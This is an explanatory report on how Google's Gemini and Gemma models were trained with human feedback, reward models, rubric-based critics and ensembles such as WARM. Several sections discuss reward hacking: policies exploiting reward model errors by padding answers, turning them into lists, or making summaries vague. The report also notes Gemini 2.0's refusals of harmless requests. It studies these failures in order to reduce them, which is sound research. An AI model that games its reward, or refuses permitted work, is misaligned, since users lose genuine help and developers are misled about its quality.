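The difference matters when the two models rank responses differently. Suppose a user asks how to sharpen a kitchen knife, and the preference data contain many comparisons in which raters preferred refusals to answers about knives. The Data Reward Model scores a refusal 0.9 and a helpful answer 0.6. The Critic's rubric allows refusals only when no safe answer exists, so it scores the refusal 0 and the helpful answer 1. If the total reward is the first score plus w times the second, the helpful answer wins whenever w is greater than 0.3.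 An engineer can reverse the result by editing a rubric or changing w, without new rater judgments. Google has not published the rubrics or explained how it combined the two scores.

The Gemini team reported that the Gemini 2.0 models were substantially safer than the 1.5 models but refused many harmless requests, and that it had worked to reduce such refusals in Gemini 2.5. Its stated aims included refusing only when no answer could meet the user's goals without breaking a policy. The team also published automated measurements comparing two Flash models, the smaller and faster versions of Gemini, with Gemini 1.5 Flash.

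| Change from Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Policy violations, English text | −12.7% | −8.2% |
| Helpfulness and instruction following | −13.2% | +13.6% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash was much more helpful than its predecessor but kept only part of the reduction in violations. The team expected some such loss from models more willing to engage with borderline prompts. It checked flagged answers by hand and concluded that the losses were overwhelmingly false alarms or not egregious. Because the models also differed in their initial training and fine-tuning, the figures do not show how much the Critic or the Data Reward Model contributed.

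People still talked to models to find failures, compared candidate answers and helped revise answers for supervised fine-tuning. Policy experts contributed rules to the judges used in red teaming, and people reviewed additional guidelines written by Gemini. Models took over much of the repetitive work, including finding prompts, grading answers against rubrics and running evaluations during training. A written rule can therefore affect a very large number of rewards, and the people who write it may have more influence on the model than any individual rater.

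### The standard sentence in the model cards

Google's model cards cover the same subject briefly. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* describes the post-training data as vetted instructions paired with responses, "in addition to human preference and tool-use data". The card for the smaller model, *Gemini 2.5 Flash*, contains the same sentence. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, part of the center's assessment of developers' openness, includes the sentence as an example in an answer about how Google acquires its data. The assessors scored the answer 0.

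Google DeepMind rewrote the sentence for Gemini 3 Pro, listing the post-training data as "different types of instruction tuning data", reinforcement learning data and human-preference data. The new version no longer mentions tool-use data or paired responses, and the word "vetted" is gone. Reinforcement learning data are new to the list. The next sentence suggests what they contain by referring to techniques that can use data on multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving. Tool-use data were probably still included, since Google recommended Gemini 3 Pro for work as an agent, which normally depends on tools, and tool-use examples could fall under the other categories.

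Google DeepMind described the Gemini 3 Pro model card as giving more essential information than earlier cards, and it does give more on the origins of the data. The listed sources include licensed data, synthetic data, data from Google's workforce and users' interactions with the model. But the list covers the training data as a whole, so it does not show whether users' ratings of answers, for example, are used to train a reward model. The card does not mention reward models. It lists reinforcement learning from human and critic feedback among its safety measures, without the explanation given in the Gemini 2.5 report.

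Later cards in the Gemini 3 series can be even shorter. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card instead of describing the training data, because the newer model is based on the older one.

| Document | What it contains on human preferences and reward models | Missing compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 report, 2024 | tuning on human preference data | (compared with Gemini 1.0) an account of the four stages |
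| Gemini 2.5 Pro preview card, May 2025 | human preference data; human and critic feedback | the reference to the Gemini 1.0 report |
| *Gemini 2.5*, June 2025 | reward modeling as a stage; the Data Reward Model and the Critic; sources of reward | nothing on this subject |
| Gemini 3 Pro card, November 2025 | human-preference data; human and critic feedback | reward modeling, how the feedback works, verifiable and generative rewards |
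| Gemini 3.1 Pro card, February 2026 | a reference to the Gemini 3 Pro card | any description of training data |

The change in the type of document explains much of this pattern. In May 2025, Google DeepMind promised a detailed technical report for each model family, and the Gemini 2.5 report followed in June. The Gemini 3 Pro card contains no such promise. Google has published cards often since then, and Google DeepMind's index lists 16 Gemini cards dated 2026.

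For Gemini 4, Google returned to publishing a long document, but with a different purpose. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers model training in about one page of a chapter on safeguards. Its assessment of loss of control, the risk that people could no longer direct or stop the system, runs from page 63 to beyond page 90.

### Less disclosure or a different method?

The shrinking descriptions could mean that Google relies less on human feedback, or only that it writes less about it. The documents contain evidence for both.

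Several statements indicate that Google kept using human feedback. Google mentioned human preference data for Gemini 1.5, 2.5 and 3 Pro. The Gemini 2.5 report lists reward modeling as a stage of post-training, and its safety chapter describes people comparing answers much as they did for Gemini 1.0. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind listed human feedback among its methods. That an eight-page card doesn't mention a "reward model" is therefore weak evidence that Google had stopped using one.

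Other statements describe a real change. For Gemini 2.5, the team reported more reinforcement learning, a focus on rewards from checks and judges, and a Critic that can be revised without new human data. The Gemini 3 Pro card's new category of reinforcement learning data suggests a similar change, since the nearby examples include theorem-proving, and a theorem prover can check a formal proof without human preference judgments.

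These changes could reduce the share of training that depends on human preferences without reducing the amount. For example, a developer might use 100 units of computing power for reinforcement learning, 60 of them with a reward model fitted to human choices. In the next generation, it might use 500 units, 100 of them with such a model. The share would fall from 60% to 20%, while the amount would rise by two thirds. Google has not published the share or the amount for any Gemini model.

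The decline in disclosure is also uneven. The Gemini 2.5 safety chapter is in some ways more informative about the design of the reward than the Gemini 1.0 report, which has no equivalent of the Critic or its rubrics. But Google disclosed less about the effect of human feedback. For Gemini 1.0, it published a comparison of the same model with and without RLHF on questions about images. Neither the Gemini 2.5 report nor the Gemini 3 Pro card has a comparable test, so outsiders cannot tell from them whether human feedback now contributes more or less than it did.

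## What the four Gemma reports disclose

Each of the four Gemma reports spends about a page or less on post-training, but together they contain several details missing from the much longer Gemini reports. These include some information about the size of reward models and the names of reinforcement learning algorithms, neither of which Google has published for its Gemini assistants.

### Two accounts of Gemma 1

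*Gemma* reports that the example answers for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and the preference labels were all in English. The Gemma Team found both SFT and RLHF important for the models' results in automatic tests and human comparisons, but published no scores for a model without RLHF.

In the first version of the report, from February 2024, the team said it used a variant of REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992, with a KL penalty relative to the SFT model. The standard RLHF objective therefore describes Gemma 1.0's training well. REINFORCE usually compares each answer's reward with a baseline, such as the average reward of other answers. If the average is 0.8, an answer that scores 1.2 becomes more probable and one that scores 0.4 becomes less probable, each in proportion to its distance from the average. The team did not give the strength of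 the penalty or explain how its variant differed from the original method.

In April 2024, the team revised the report to cover Gemma 1.1, an update of the same two models, and replaced the earlier description of the algorithm with "a novel reinforcement learning algorithm". *BOND* (2024), which appeared that July, identifies the algorithm behind Gemma 1.1 as J-BOND. J-BOND trains a policy to write, in one attempt, the sort of answer that a reward model would score highest among several. The vaguer wording thus coincided with a real change of method, but the revised report names neither algorithm.

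In *Google ships it*, the researcher Nathan Lambert (2024) took the first version as confirmation of rumours that Google used REINFORCE for RLHF. The report supports this only for Gemma 1.0, because the team wrote "similarly to Gemini" about collecting preferences and fitting the reward function but described REINFORCE in a separate sentence. Lambert also listed "a larger reward model" among Google's methods, citing the team's remark that it relied on a high-capacity model. But in the report that model is the autorater that compares the policy's answers with a baseline's, and the team did not give the reward model's size. Lambert may still have been right, because the experiments in *BOND* paired the same Gemma models with a "large previously trained reward model".

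The autorater gave the team a way to assess the policy separately from the reward model. For the comparisons used in SFT, the team shuffled the order of each pair of answers and had some judges write out their reasoning or follow rubrics. The team did not explain how it used such comparisons against reward hacking during RLHF, but a hypothetical example shows how they can help. Suppose that after 1,000 training steps the average reward is 1.0 and the autorater prefers the policy's answers to the baseline's 58% of the time. After 3,000 steps the reward has risen to 1.6, but the autorater prefers the policy's answers only 54% of the time. The policy has probably started to exploit the reward model, and the developers can return to the earlier version or strengthen the KL penalty.

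### The human evaluation of Gemma 1.1

The Gemma Team compared both versions of Gemma 1 with Mistral 7B v0.2 Instruct. It used about 1,000 prompts on instruction following, including creative writing and coding, and about 400 on basic safety. The percentages below are win rates against Mistral's model, so 50% means raters liked the two equally.

| Model | Instructions, Gemma 1.0 | Instructions, Gemma 1.1 | Safety, Gemma 1.0 | Safety, Gemma 1.1 |
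|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 51.7% | 61.2% | 58% | 63.5% |
| 2B | 41.6% | 45% | 56.5% | 60.1% |

The team split ties evenly between the two models, which affects the win rate most when ties are common, as they were in the safety tests. Raters preferred the 7B version of Gemma 1.0 on 42.9% of safety comparisons, preferred Mistral's model on 26.9% and called the other 30.2% a tie. Adding half of the ties to Gemma's wins gives the published win rate of 58%. Leaving the ties out would give 61.5%, and counting them as losses would give 42.9%.

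The published confidence intervals may also be too narrow. For the 7B version of Gemma 1.0, the 95% interval on instructions runs from 49.6% to 53.8%, which requires roughly 1,800 independent ratings. The interval on safety runs from 55.9% to 60.1%, which requires almost 1,500, or more than three per prompt. The team therefore probably collected several ratings per prompt. Ratings of the same prompt tend to agree, so they carry less information than the same number of ratings of different prompts.

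Between the two versions, the 7B model gained 9.5 points on instruction following and the 2B model gained 3.4. *BOND* cites the 7B model's lead over Mistral's as an example of J-BOND's competitive performance, but the two companies' models differ in more than the algorithm. The gain over Gemma 1.0 is better evidence of the algorithm's effect, though the Gemma Team did not say whether it had also changed the preference data or the reward model.

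Automatic safety tests gave more mixed results. BBQ is a set of questions about social groups, and for some of them the correct answer is that the text does not say. On these, the 7B model's accuracy fell from 92.5% to 86.1% from Gemma 1.0 to 1.1. On questions whose answer is in the text, it rose from 72.0% to 85.1%. Gemma 1.1 may simply have been more likely to give a definite answer, which raters may like even when the text does not justify it.

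A win rate also depends on the opposing model. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 2* (2024) reports that the 7B version of Gemma 1.1 had a 42.8% win rate against OpenAI's GPT-4o when raters compared the two on a set of safety prompts.

### The larger reward model of Gemma 2

Google DeepMind trained the Gemma 2 reward model on "labelled English-only preference data". This wording does not specify who labelled the data. The term RLHF suggests that people did, and human raters supplied Gemma 1's labels, but an autorater could have supplied some of Gemma 2's. The RLHF algorithm was similar to Gemma 1.1's, so it was presumably a form of J-BOND.

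The reward model was different, and "an order of magnitude larger than the policy". Google DeepMind gave no parameter count for it, but the exact sizes of the three policies allow an estimate. The last column of the table shows what would follow if all three policies had shared one reward model of 85 billion parameters, a size chosen here for illustration.

| Policy | Parameters | Ten times as many | Size of an 85-billion-parameter reward model relative to the policy |
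|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.6 billion | 26 billion | 33 times |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9.2 billion | 92 billion | 9 times |
| Gemma 2 27B | 27.2 billion | 272 billion | 3 times |

If Google DeepMind meant a factor of ten for each policy, it used three reward models, the largest with about 270 billion parameters. If it meant the nearest power of ten, the factor could be anywhere from about 3.2 to 32, and a single reward model of around 85 billion parameters would very nearly fit all three policies. The comparison may also apply to only one of the three policies. In the first two cases, at least one reward model was several times larger than any Gemma 2 model. Google has published the weights of the policies but not of the reward models, so outsiders cannot examine the scores used to train these open models.

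A large reward model is less expensive to use than its size suggests, because it only reads each answer, while the policy has to write it word by word, and because developers need it only during training. Lambert pointed out that a developer can pay for a large reward model once to improve a small model that people will then run many times. The Gemma 2 report does not test whether the reward model's extra size helped. Its ablations, experiments that change one part of a system to measure its effect, cover distillation, the model's architecture and the formatting of prompts.

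Google DeepMind also oriented the new reward model towards multi-turn conversations. If a user asks for a letter to a landlord and, three messages later, asks for a shorter version, a breezy two-line note might look like a good reply to the last message. A rater would have to read the whole conversation to see that the tone is wrong for a landlord. Comparisons of answers to single questions contain no such cases. Google DeepMind did not disclose whether raters judged one late reply or complete conversations. If they judged single replies, the reward model would give little credit for an early clarifying question that saves the user trouble later.

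For evaluation, raters held complete conversations based on 500 scenarios, such as making a plan or learning something new. They sent an average of 8.4 messages per conversation and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. The average rating was 3.32 for the 7B version of Gemma 1.1, 3.64 for Gemma 2 2B and 4.20 for Gemma 2 27B. The new reward model may have helped even the smallest Gemma 2 model score higher than the larger Gemma 1.1 model, but Google DeepMind had also changed the initial training and the example answers.

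Some of the new prompts came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of conversations with various companies' chatbots. Google DeepMind used the prompts "but not the answers". A larger teacher model wrote most of the example answers for SFT, and Google DeepMind reused the same prompts in reinforcement learning. Members of the public therefore influenced which requests Gemma 2 was trained on, but their views of the original answers were not used in its training. The prompts may also have prepared the model for the Arena leaderboard, which LMSYS ran at the time.

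As a last step, Google DeepMind averaged the weights of policies from training runs with different settings. The Gemma 3 report is the first to describe doing the same with reward models.

### Several kinds of reward in Gemma 3

Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) gives the most complete list of rewards in the series. In reinforcement learning, the policy learned from weight-averaged reward models "trained with human feedback data", the results of running code, and known answers to mathematics problems. The training also aimed to improve reasoning, instruction following and multilingual ability, and to reduce harmful behaviour.

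These rewards use different scales. A check on a mathematics problem might give 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, while a learned reward model's scores for a good letter and a poor one might differ by 0.3 or by 3. If developers add these rewards or average them over a mixed batch, the type with the larger spread has more influence on training. J-BOND mostly avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the answers' scores, but Google DeepMind did not say whether its later version does the same.

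Google DeepMind trained Gemma 3 with "improved versions of BOND", WARM and WARP. WARM averages the weights of several reward models, and WARP does the same for separately trained policies. Google DeepMind did not disclose what the improvements were, how many reward models it averaged, how large they were or how much of the training used each type of reward. We therefore cannot assume that Gemma 3's reward models were ten times larger than the policy, as reported for Gemma 2.

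Human judgments may also have reached Gemma 3 indirectly, through distillation. In distillation, a small model, the student, learns to match a larger teacher's probabilities for the possible next words, instead of learning only from the word that appears in an example. Google DeepMind used "a large IT teacher" (IT stands for instruction-tuned) for this stage but did not name it. If the teacher had gone through RLHF, as Google's large assistants normally do, the student could pick up raters' preferences about the teacher's answers. A polite refusal by Gemma 3 may therefore come more from the teacher's reward model than from its own.

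The published results don't settle how much each part contributed. The table compares the instruction-tuned 27B models of the two generations.

| Test | Gemma 2 27B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, mathematics problems | 55.6 | 89.0 |
| HiddenMath, mathematics problems | 14.8 | 60.3 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 20.4 | 29.7 |
| Global MMLU-Lite, knowledge in several languages | 68.6 | 75.1 |
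| SimpleQA, short factual questions | 9.2 | 10.0 |

The largest gains were in mathematics, where Google DeepMind could check answers automatically. This is consistent with verifiable rewards causing much of the improvement, but a teacher that was strong in mathematics or the changes to initial training could also explain it. The ablations in the report cover attention layers, memory use, long inputs, the size of the teacher in initial training, and image processing. None removes the reward models or replaces the averaged ones with a single model, so the report doesn't measure what human feedback added.

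### What "similar" covers in Gemma 4

Google released Gemma 4 in April 2026, and Google DeepMind published the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* in July. Google DeepMind wrote that it had used "a similar post-training approach as in Gemma 3" and added a thinking mode, in which the model can write out its reasoning before it answers. The report has no separate account of rewards, reward models or raters. Its paragraph on filtering post-training data repeats the one in the Gemma 3 report almost word for word.

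"Similar" most naturally means that Google DeepMind again combined distillation with reinforcement learning, and that reward models trained on human feedback supplied part of the reward. If Google DeepMind had stopped using human feedback, it would probably have mentioned this alongside the thinking mode, which it called a significant difference. The list of core contributors is weak evidence for this reading, since it includes Pier Giuseppe Sessa and Alexandre Ramé, whose papers the Gemma 3 report cites for BOND, WARM and WARP.

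The Gemma 4 report doesn't support more specific conclusions. It neither names these three methods nor cites the papers, which could mean that Google DeepMind had replaced the methods or only that it kept the section short. The word "similar" would also still apply if the company had switched from several averaged reward models to one, or had used autoraters for half of the preference labels.

Google DeepMind did not disclose whether it scored only the final answer or also the reasoning when training Gemma 4's thinking mode. Scoring only the answer leaves the policy free to reason in any way that leads to a good answer, while scoring the reasoning as well may teach it to write reasoning that looks convincing to the judge. The 31B model scored 89.2% on the 2026 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, compared with 20.8% for Gemma 3 27B. Training with verifiable rewards could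 help explain the gain, but the report does not link the two.

### English-only labels and other languages

Google DeepMind did not train Gemma 1 or Gemma 2 specifically for strong multilingual performance, and the preference labels covered only English answers. Developers soon adapted the models to other languages. Google DeepMind pointed to Navarasa 2.0, a version of Gemma for 15 Indian languages. Such projects are easier because the models share a large vocabulary with Gemini that covers many languages.

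Only some preferences carry over between languages. When a rater picks the correct English explanation of a tax rule, the reward model learns something that should also hold in German. But two German replies to a bank customer might differ only in using the formal "Sie" or the informal "du". Both words translate to "you" in English, so English comparisons can't show which form customers prefer.

Experiments suggest that much of what a reward model learns in one language carries over to others. In *Reuse Your Rewards*, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on judgments in one language and used them to improve models that answered in another. They tested summarization in six languages and open-ended conversation in three. For some of the language pairs, native or advanced speakers compared these models with ones that had only gone through SFT. In the best case, they preferred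 the model improved with a foreign-language reward model more than 70% of the time. English was usually among the best source languages, possibly because it had more raters or more careful ones.

A reward model from another language sometimes worked even better than one trained on the target language. Wu and colleagues suggested that a policy is less able to exploit the errors of a foreign-language reward model. If a Spanish reward model gives extra points for certain Spanish words, a Spanish policy can learn to use them, but an English reward model would favor words that the Spanish policy rarely writes. The direct evidence for this explanation is thin, since simple word counts accounted for 65% of the variation in reward model scores within a language and 63% across languages. Wu and colleagues also acknowledged that people may judge answers differently across languages when culture matters.

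These experiments differ somewhat from the training of Gemma 2. Wu and colleagues had the policy answer in the target language and scored those answers with a reward model trained on another language. Gemma 2's reinforcement learning used the same prompts as SFT, whose data were English-only. The policy was therefore trained in English, so any benefit in German had to come from changes that this training made to the policy.

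*RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* (2024) covers this situation more directly, with a model built for 23 languages. Training on English preferences alone improved its answers in other languages, with a win rate of 46.4%. A win rate below half can still be an improvement if the remaining comparisons include ties as well as losses. Adding preference data in all the languages raised the rate to 53.4%. Gains in languages absent from the training data were up to 8.3 points higher with RLOO than with DPO. RLOO, a variant of REINFORCE, scores new answers that the policy writes during training, while DPO learns from a fixed set of preferences. Gemma 1 and Gemma 2 also learned from newly written answers, which should have helped their gains carry over to other languages.

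In the same experiments, the final 23-language model won an average of 69.5% of comparisons with Gemma 1.1 7B across all 23 languages. Preference data may not account for most of that lead, because the Gemma Team had trained its model mainly on English text from the start.

Languages with little training text probably benefit least. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) describes models each trained in one of eleven languages with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt. Reasoning gains carried over well between languages with a moderate or large amount of training text, but training in the language itself made more difference for Swahili and Telugu. English was often not the best language to train in, and for two of the models, training in Bengali produced the best results in Chinese. These findings concern reasoning, so they may not hold for preferences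 about tone or style.

With Gemma 3, Google DeepMind made multilingual ability an explicit aim of reinforcement learning. It also added more multilingual text to the initial training and adopted a vocabulary that is more balanced across languages. Google DeepMind no longer described the preference data as "English-only", but it did not state that it had collected labels in other languages. It could have pursued multilingual ability without such labels by training the policy to imitate a multilingual teacher, rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems, which are the same in any language, or scoring non-English answers with a reward model trained on English labels, much as in the experiments by Wu and colleagues. None of these methods would reliably teach the policy local preferences, such as whether a customer in Munich expects the formal "Sie".

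## Experiments on combining several reward models

Developers usually test a reward model on comparisons held back from its training data. The answers in those comparisons resemble ones raters have already judged, but reinforcement learning gradually moves the policy towards different kinds of answers. Two reward models that are equally accurate on the old answers can disagree sharply about the new ones. If their mistakes differ, combining several models should make it harder for a policy to exploit any one model's mistakes. Google researchers tested both combining the models' scores and averaging their weights. The Gemma 3 report lists the weight-averaging method, WARM, among its methods.

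### Agreement on familiar answers, disagreement on new ones

In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues built sets of reward models that differed only in their random seeds. They trained T5, an earlier Google language model, from scratch five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). Each run used a different seed, a number that determines the model's starting weights and the sample of text it sees. They then fine-tuned each model into a reward model five times, changing only the fine-tuning seed, which gave them 25 reward models for each task and size.

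The experiments used three tasks. In TL;DR, the policy summarises Reddit posts, and in Helpfulness, it writes an assistant's next reply in a conversation. People supplied the preference data for both. In XSum/NLI, the policy summarises news articles, and a reward model trained on individually labelled examples instead of comparisons estimates whether the article supports the summary.

The 25 models in each group were almost equally accurate on held-back data. The largest ones matched the human choice on TL;DR 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. Eisenstein and colleagues then used a policy to generate 16 summaries of each post and had each reward model score them. Pairs of the largest models gave the same summary the highest score 57% of the time if they came from the same initial training run, and 40% of the time if they came from different runs.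 Picking at random would give about 6%.

A reward model also gives inflated scores to the summaries it selects. When a reward model selected the best of 64 summaries, it scored its selection 2.88 on average, compared with 0.67 for a random summary. Other reward models from the same initial run scored the selected summaries 2.63, and models from different initial runs scored them 2.35. The apparent improvement over a random summary was therefore 11% smaller when measured with models from the same initial run, and about a quarter smaller with models from different runs.

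The reward models' rankings of the policy's summaries diverged further as reinforcement learning on TL;DR went on, especially when the KL penalty was weak. The human comparisons don't determine how a reward model should score answers unlike any in the data, so those scores depend on chance, and the results suggest that much of the outcome is set before fine-tuning begins.

### Combining the scores

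A prediction ensemble scores each answer with several reward models and combines the results. Suppose an off-topic answer gets −0.5, −0.3, −0.4, −0.6 and 2.0 from five models, while a decent answer gets 0.3 from all of them. A policy trained with the fifth model alone would learn to write the off-topic answer. The off-topic answer's five scores average 0.04, so the ensemble ranks the decent answer higher. More cautious rules lower the off-topic answer's score further, to −0.4 with the median, −0.6 with the minimum, and about −0.95 with the mean minus the standard deviation.

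These cautious rules work only if the models' scores are comparable. The Bradley-Terry formula determines only the differences between scores, so one model may score every answer to a prompt around 5 and another around 0. The minimum would then always come from the second model. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by adding a small penalty during training that pulled the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

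They first tested the ensembles with best-of-n, a method without reinforcement learning in which the policy writes many answers and the one with the highest combined score is returned. For ensembles that averaged five models' scores, the table shows how often the returned answer beat an ordinary answer from the SFT model. The policy wrote 64 answers per prompt for TL;DR and 32 for Helpfulness.

| Task and reward model size | One model | Five models, same initial training | Five models, different initial training |
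|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| TL;DR, 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| TL;DR, 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Helpfulness, 220 million | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Helpfulness, 770 million | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Helpfulness, 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

Both kinds of ensemble beat a single model in every row, and the ensembles with different initial training did best. But the gain was moderate. On TL;DR, five 770-million-parameter models with different initial training did about as well as one 3-billion-parameter model, which has slightly fewer parameters than the five combined. The choice of rule made little difference. Plain averaging was usually best or close to it, although the cautious rules did slightly better with the smaller reward models on TL;DR.

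Ensembles helped most when reinforcement learning optimized the policy strongly. The next table shows the average score that a larger reward model, not used in training, gave the trained policy's answers on Helpfulness. The smallest reward models provided the training rewards, and a lower β means a weaker KL penalty.

| β | One model | Five models, same initial training | Five models, different initial training |
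|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

At β = 0.1, the policy stayed close to its starting point and the three methods performed almost equally well. At β = 0.025, the policies trained with one reward model and with five models from the same initial training run both collapsed. The policy trained with models from different initial runs also declined, but less. Larger reward models held up much better. With 3-billion-parameter reward models, even the policy trained with a single model scored 2.32 at β = 0.025, compared with 2.55 for the best of the averaging ensembles.

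The judge in both tables was a larger T5 reward model fitted to the same preference data as the ensembles, so it may share their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated the tests of the largest reward models with PaLM 2, which had not been fitted to those data, as the judge. The ensembles again beat the single models, but this evaluation showed more reward hacking, with win rates falling as the policy moved away from its starting point. No person judged the final answers in either test.

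Thomas Coste and colleagues had reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They used a large "gold" reward model instead of people to judge which answers were better. To make the setup more realistic, they also ran tests in which 25% of the preference labels were wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons and looked for particular kinds of reward hacking in the finished policies. Evidence from Eisenstein's group is more relevant to RLHF because human judgments can also contain systematic errors, which the gold-model setup lacked.

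### Errors that every member shares

Averaging several reward models does not remove a mistake that they all make. Eisenstein and colleagues found five such mistakes by comparing the trained policies' answers with the original preference data. In the Helpfulness data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists. After reinforcement learning with the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists. On TL;DR, the summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest passage they shared with the post. On XSum/NLI, the summaries became shorter and lost many of their numbers, since a vague summary makes fewer claims that the reward model could mark as wrong.

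These changes occurred with the most varied ensembles in the study, whose models differed in their initial training. Raters slightly preferred longer summaries, which would have encouraged all five models to reward length, and none of the models was trained on summaries as long as those the policy eventually wrote. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles reflect uncertainty reasonably well in close decisions, but that all their models can make the same mistake on answers far from the training data.

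Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, describe how shared errors limit an average. Suppose each of J models has an error with variance σ², and the average correlation between two models' errors is ρ. The variance of the averaged error is then:

σ² × (1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J)

Five models reduce the variance to a fifth if their errors are uncorrelated, but only to 0.6 of its original value if ρ is 0.5. At that correlation, no number of models can reduce it below half. Afrin and Shihab tested models from several families and estimated that four were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. This implies a correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only 1.8. The true equivalent of the four models may be higher than 1.5, because the researchers measured errors against another learned judge, and random noise in that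 judge looks like an error that all the models share.

Optimizing a policy also selects for reward model errors, so the largest errors matter as well as the average size. If errors follow a normal distribution with variance σ², the largest one among K candidate answers grows roughly with the square root of σ² × ln K. Four such models reduce the variance by a factor of 1.5, so increasing the number of candidates from 16 to 64 roughly cancels their benefit.

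Developers also cannot find an error that all the reward models share by looking for disagreement. Suppose five reward models all score a padded answer 0.8 higher than a concise one. Either the padded answer is better or all five models overrate padding, and the scores would be the same in both cases. Afrin and Shihab prove that no calculation on the scores alone can tell these cases apart, so developers need outside evidence, such as fresh human judgments or a known correct answer.

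One experiment used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A small language model wrote 32 solutions to each of 120 problems, and five reward models chose among them. The best single reward model picked a correct solution for 7.5% of the problems, while a plain average of the five models' scores did so for 10.0%. More elaborate ways of combining the scores achieved between 9.2% and 10.8%, too close to the result for plain averaging to count as better. A perfect judge would have found a correct solution for about 37% of the problems. The experiment was small and the language model weak, but the result agrees with the earlier finding that plain averaging is hard to beat.

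Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) proved in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that a policy optimised for the average of n reward models approaches the policy optimised for the average of infinitely many such models. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If the models' individual errors cancel out in the infinite average, the policy approaches the one that a perfect reward model would produce. If the models share a bias, it approaches the policy that is best under the biased reward. The proof assumes perfect optimisation, and the researchers ran no experiments on ensembles.

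Their analysis also shows why a shared error does so much damage when the KL penalty is weak. An error of size s in an answer's score multiplies that answer's relative probability by exp(s/β), where β is the weight of the KL penalty. If all the models overrate padded answers by 0.8, the factor is about 5 at β = 0.5 and about 3,000 at β = 0.1, regardless of how many models are combined.

New comparisons can correct a shared error if raters notice it, as in the feedback loop the Gemini Team described. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) reports experiments on such a loop, again using a gold reward model in place of raters. The reward models became more robust from round to round, and pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked far better than the alternatives. For most methods, the gains shrank after the third round, and a little reward hacking remained after the fourth.

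### How WARM averages the models themselves

A prediction ensemble is expensive because every answer has to pass through every member. With six reward models, scoring takes six times the memory and computation. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, proposed a cheaper method, whose name stands for weight averaged reward models. It has four steps:

1. Developers start from one language model that has gone through initial training and SFT. They add an output layer that produces a score and fit that layer first, so that later training does not disturb the rest of the model too much.
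2. They fine-tune this model M times on the same preference data. The runs see the data in different orders and use slightly different learning rates and dropout rates (dropout switches off random parts of the network during training). Some runs can also start from earlier checkpoints of the SFT stage, a variant that the researchers named Baklava.
3. They average the M resulting models weight by weight.
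4. They use the averaged model as the only reward model in reinforcement learning.

If φ₁ to φ_M are the weights of the separate models, the weights of the combined one are:

φ_WARM = (φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M) / M

It is not obvious that averaging weights should work, because a network's score is not a simple sum of its weights. A tiny network might multiply its input by one weight and then by another. With an input of 1, weights of 2 and 2 give a score of 4, and weights of 2.2 and 1.8 give 3.96, so the average score is 3.98. Averaging the weights gives 2.1 and 1.9, which produce almost the same score, 3.99.

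The general reason is that a smooth function looks nearly straight over a short distance. If φ̄ is the average of the weights and g is the gradient of the score at that point, then for each model:

score(φᵢ) ≈ score(φ̄) + g · (φᵢ − φ̄)

When we average this over all the models, the differences φᵢ − φ̄ cancel out, because φ̄ is the mean of the φᵢ. The average of the scores is then approximately the score of the averaged model. The error depends on the squares of the differences, so it is small when the models are close together.

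The approximation fails for models whose weights are far apart. In the tiny network, weights of −2 and −2 also give a score of 4. Averaging them with 2 and 2 gives two zeros, and a score of zero, although both models were right. Large networks have vast numbers of equivalent arrangements of weights, and two models trained from scratch will normally end up in different ones. Fine-tuning from a shared start keeps the models close enough. Ramé and colleagues checked this by mixing pairs of reward models in various proportions. The mixtures were at least as accurate as the two models' accuracies would predict, and often more accurate than either model.

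WARM therefore has to use models with the same initial training, whereas Eisenstein and colleagues got their best results from models with different initial training. Eisenstein and colleagues noted this restriction in a later version of their paper. In their best-of-n test on TL;DR with the largest models, an ensemble of five models from the same initial training run gained 2.0 points over a single model, while a more varied ensemble gained 4.7. Ramé and colleagues acknowledged that a prediction ensemble can combine different architectures and initial training runs. It can also lower the reward when its members disagree, which a single averaged model cannot do. Ramé and colleagues responded to this second point that, in the experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, rules that used disagreement often did no better than a plain average.

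### Why weight averaging might filter out noise

Ramé and colleagues argued that averaging weights, as WARM does, approximates averaging scores with less computation and also removes patterns that only a few of the training runs have picked up. Their argument uses a simplified two-layer network. The first layer detects features of an answer, such as whether it contradicts the source, and the second turns these features into a score.

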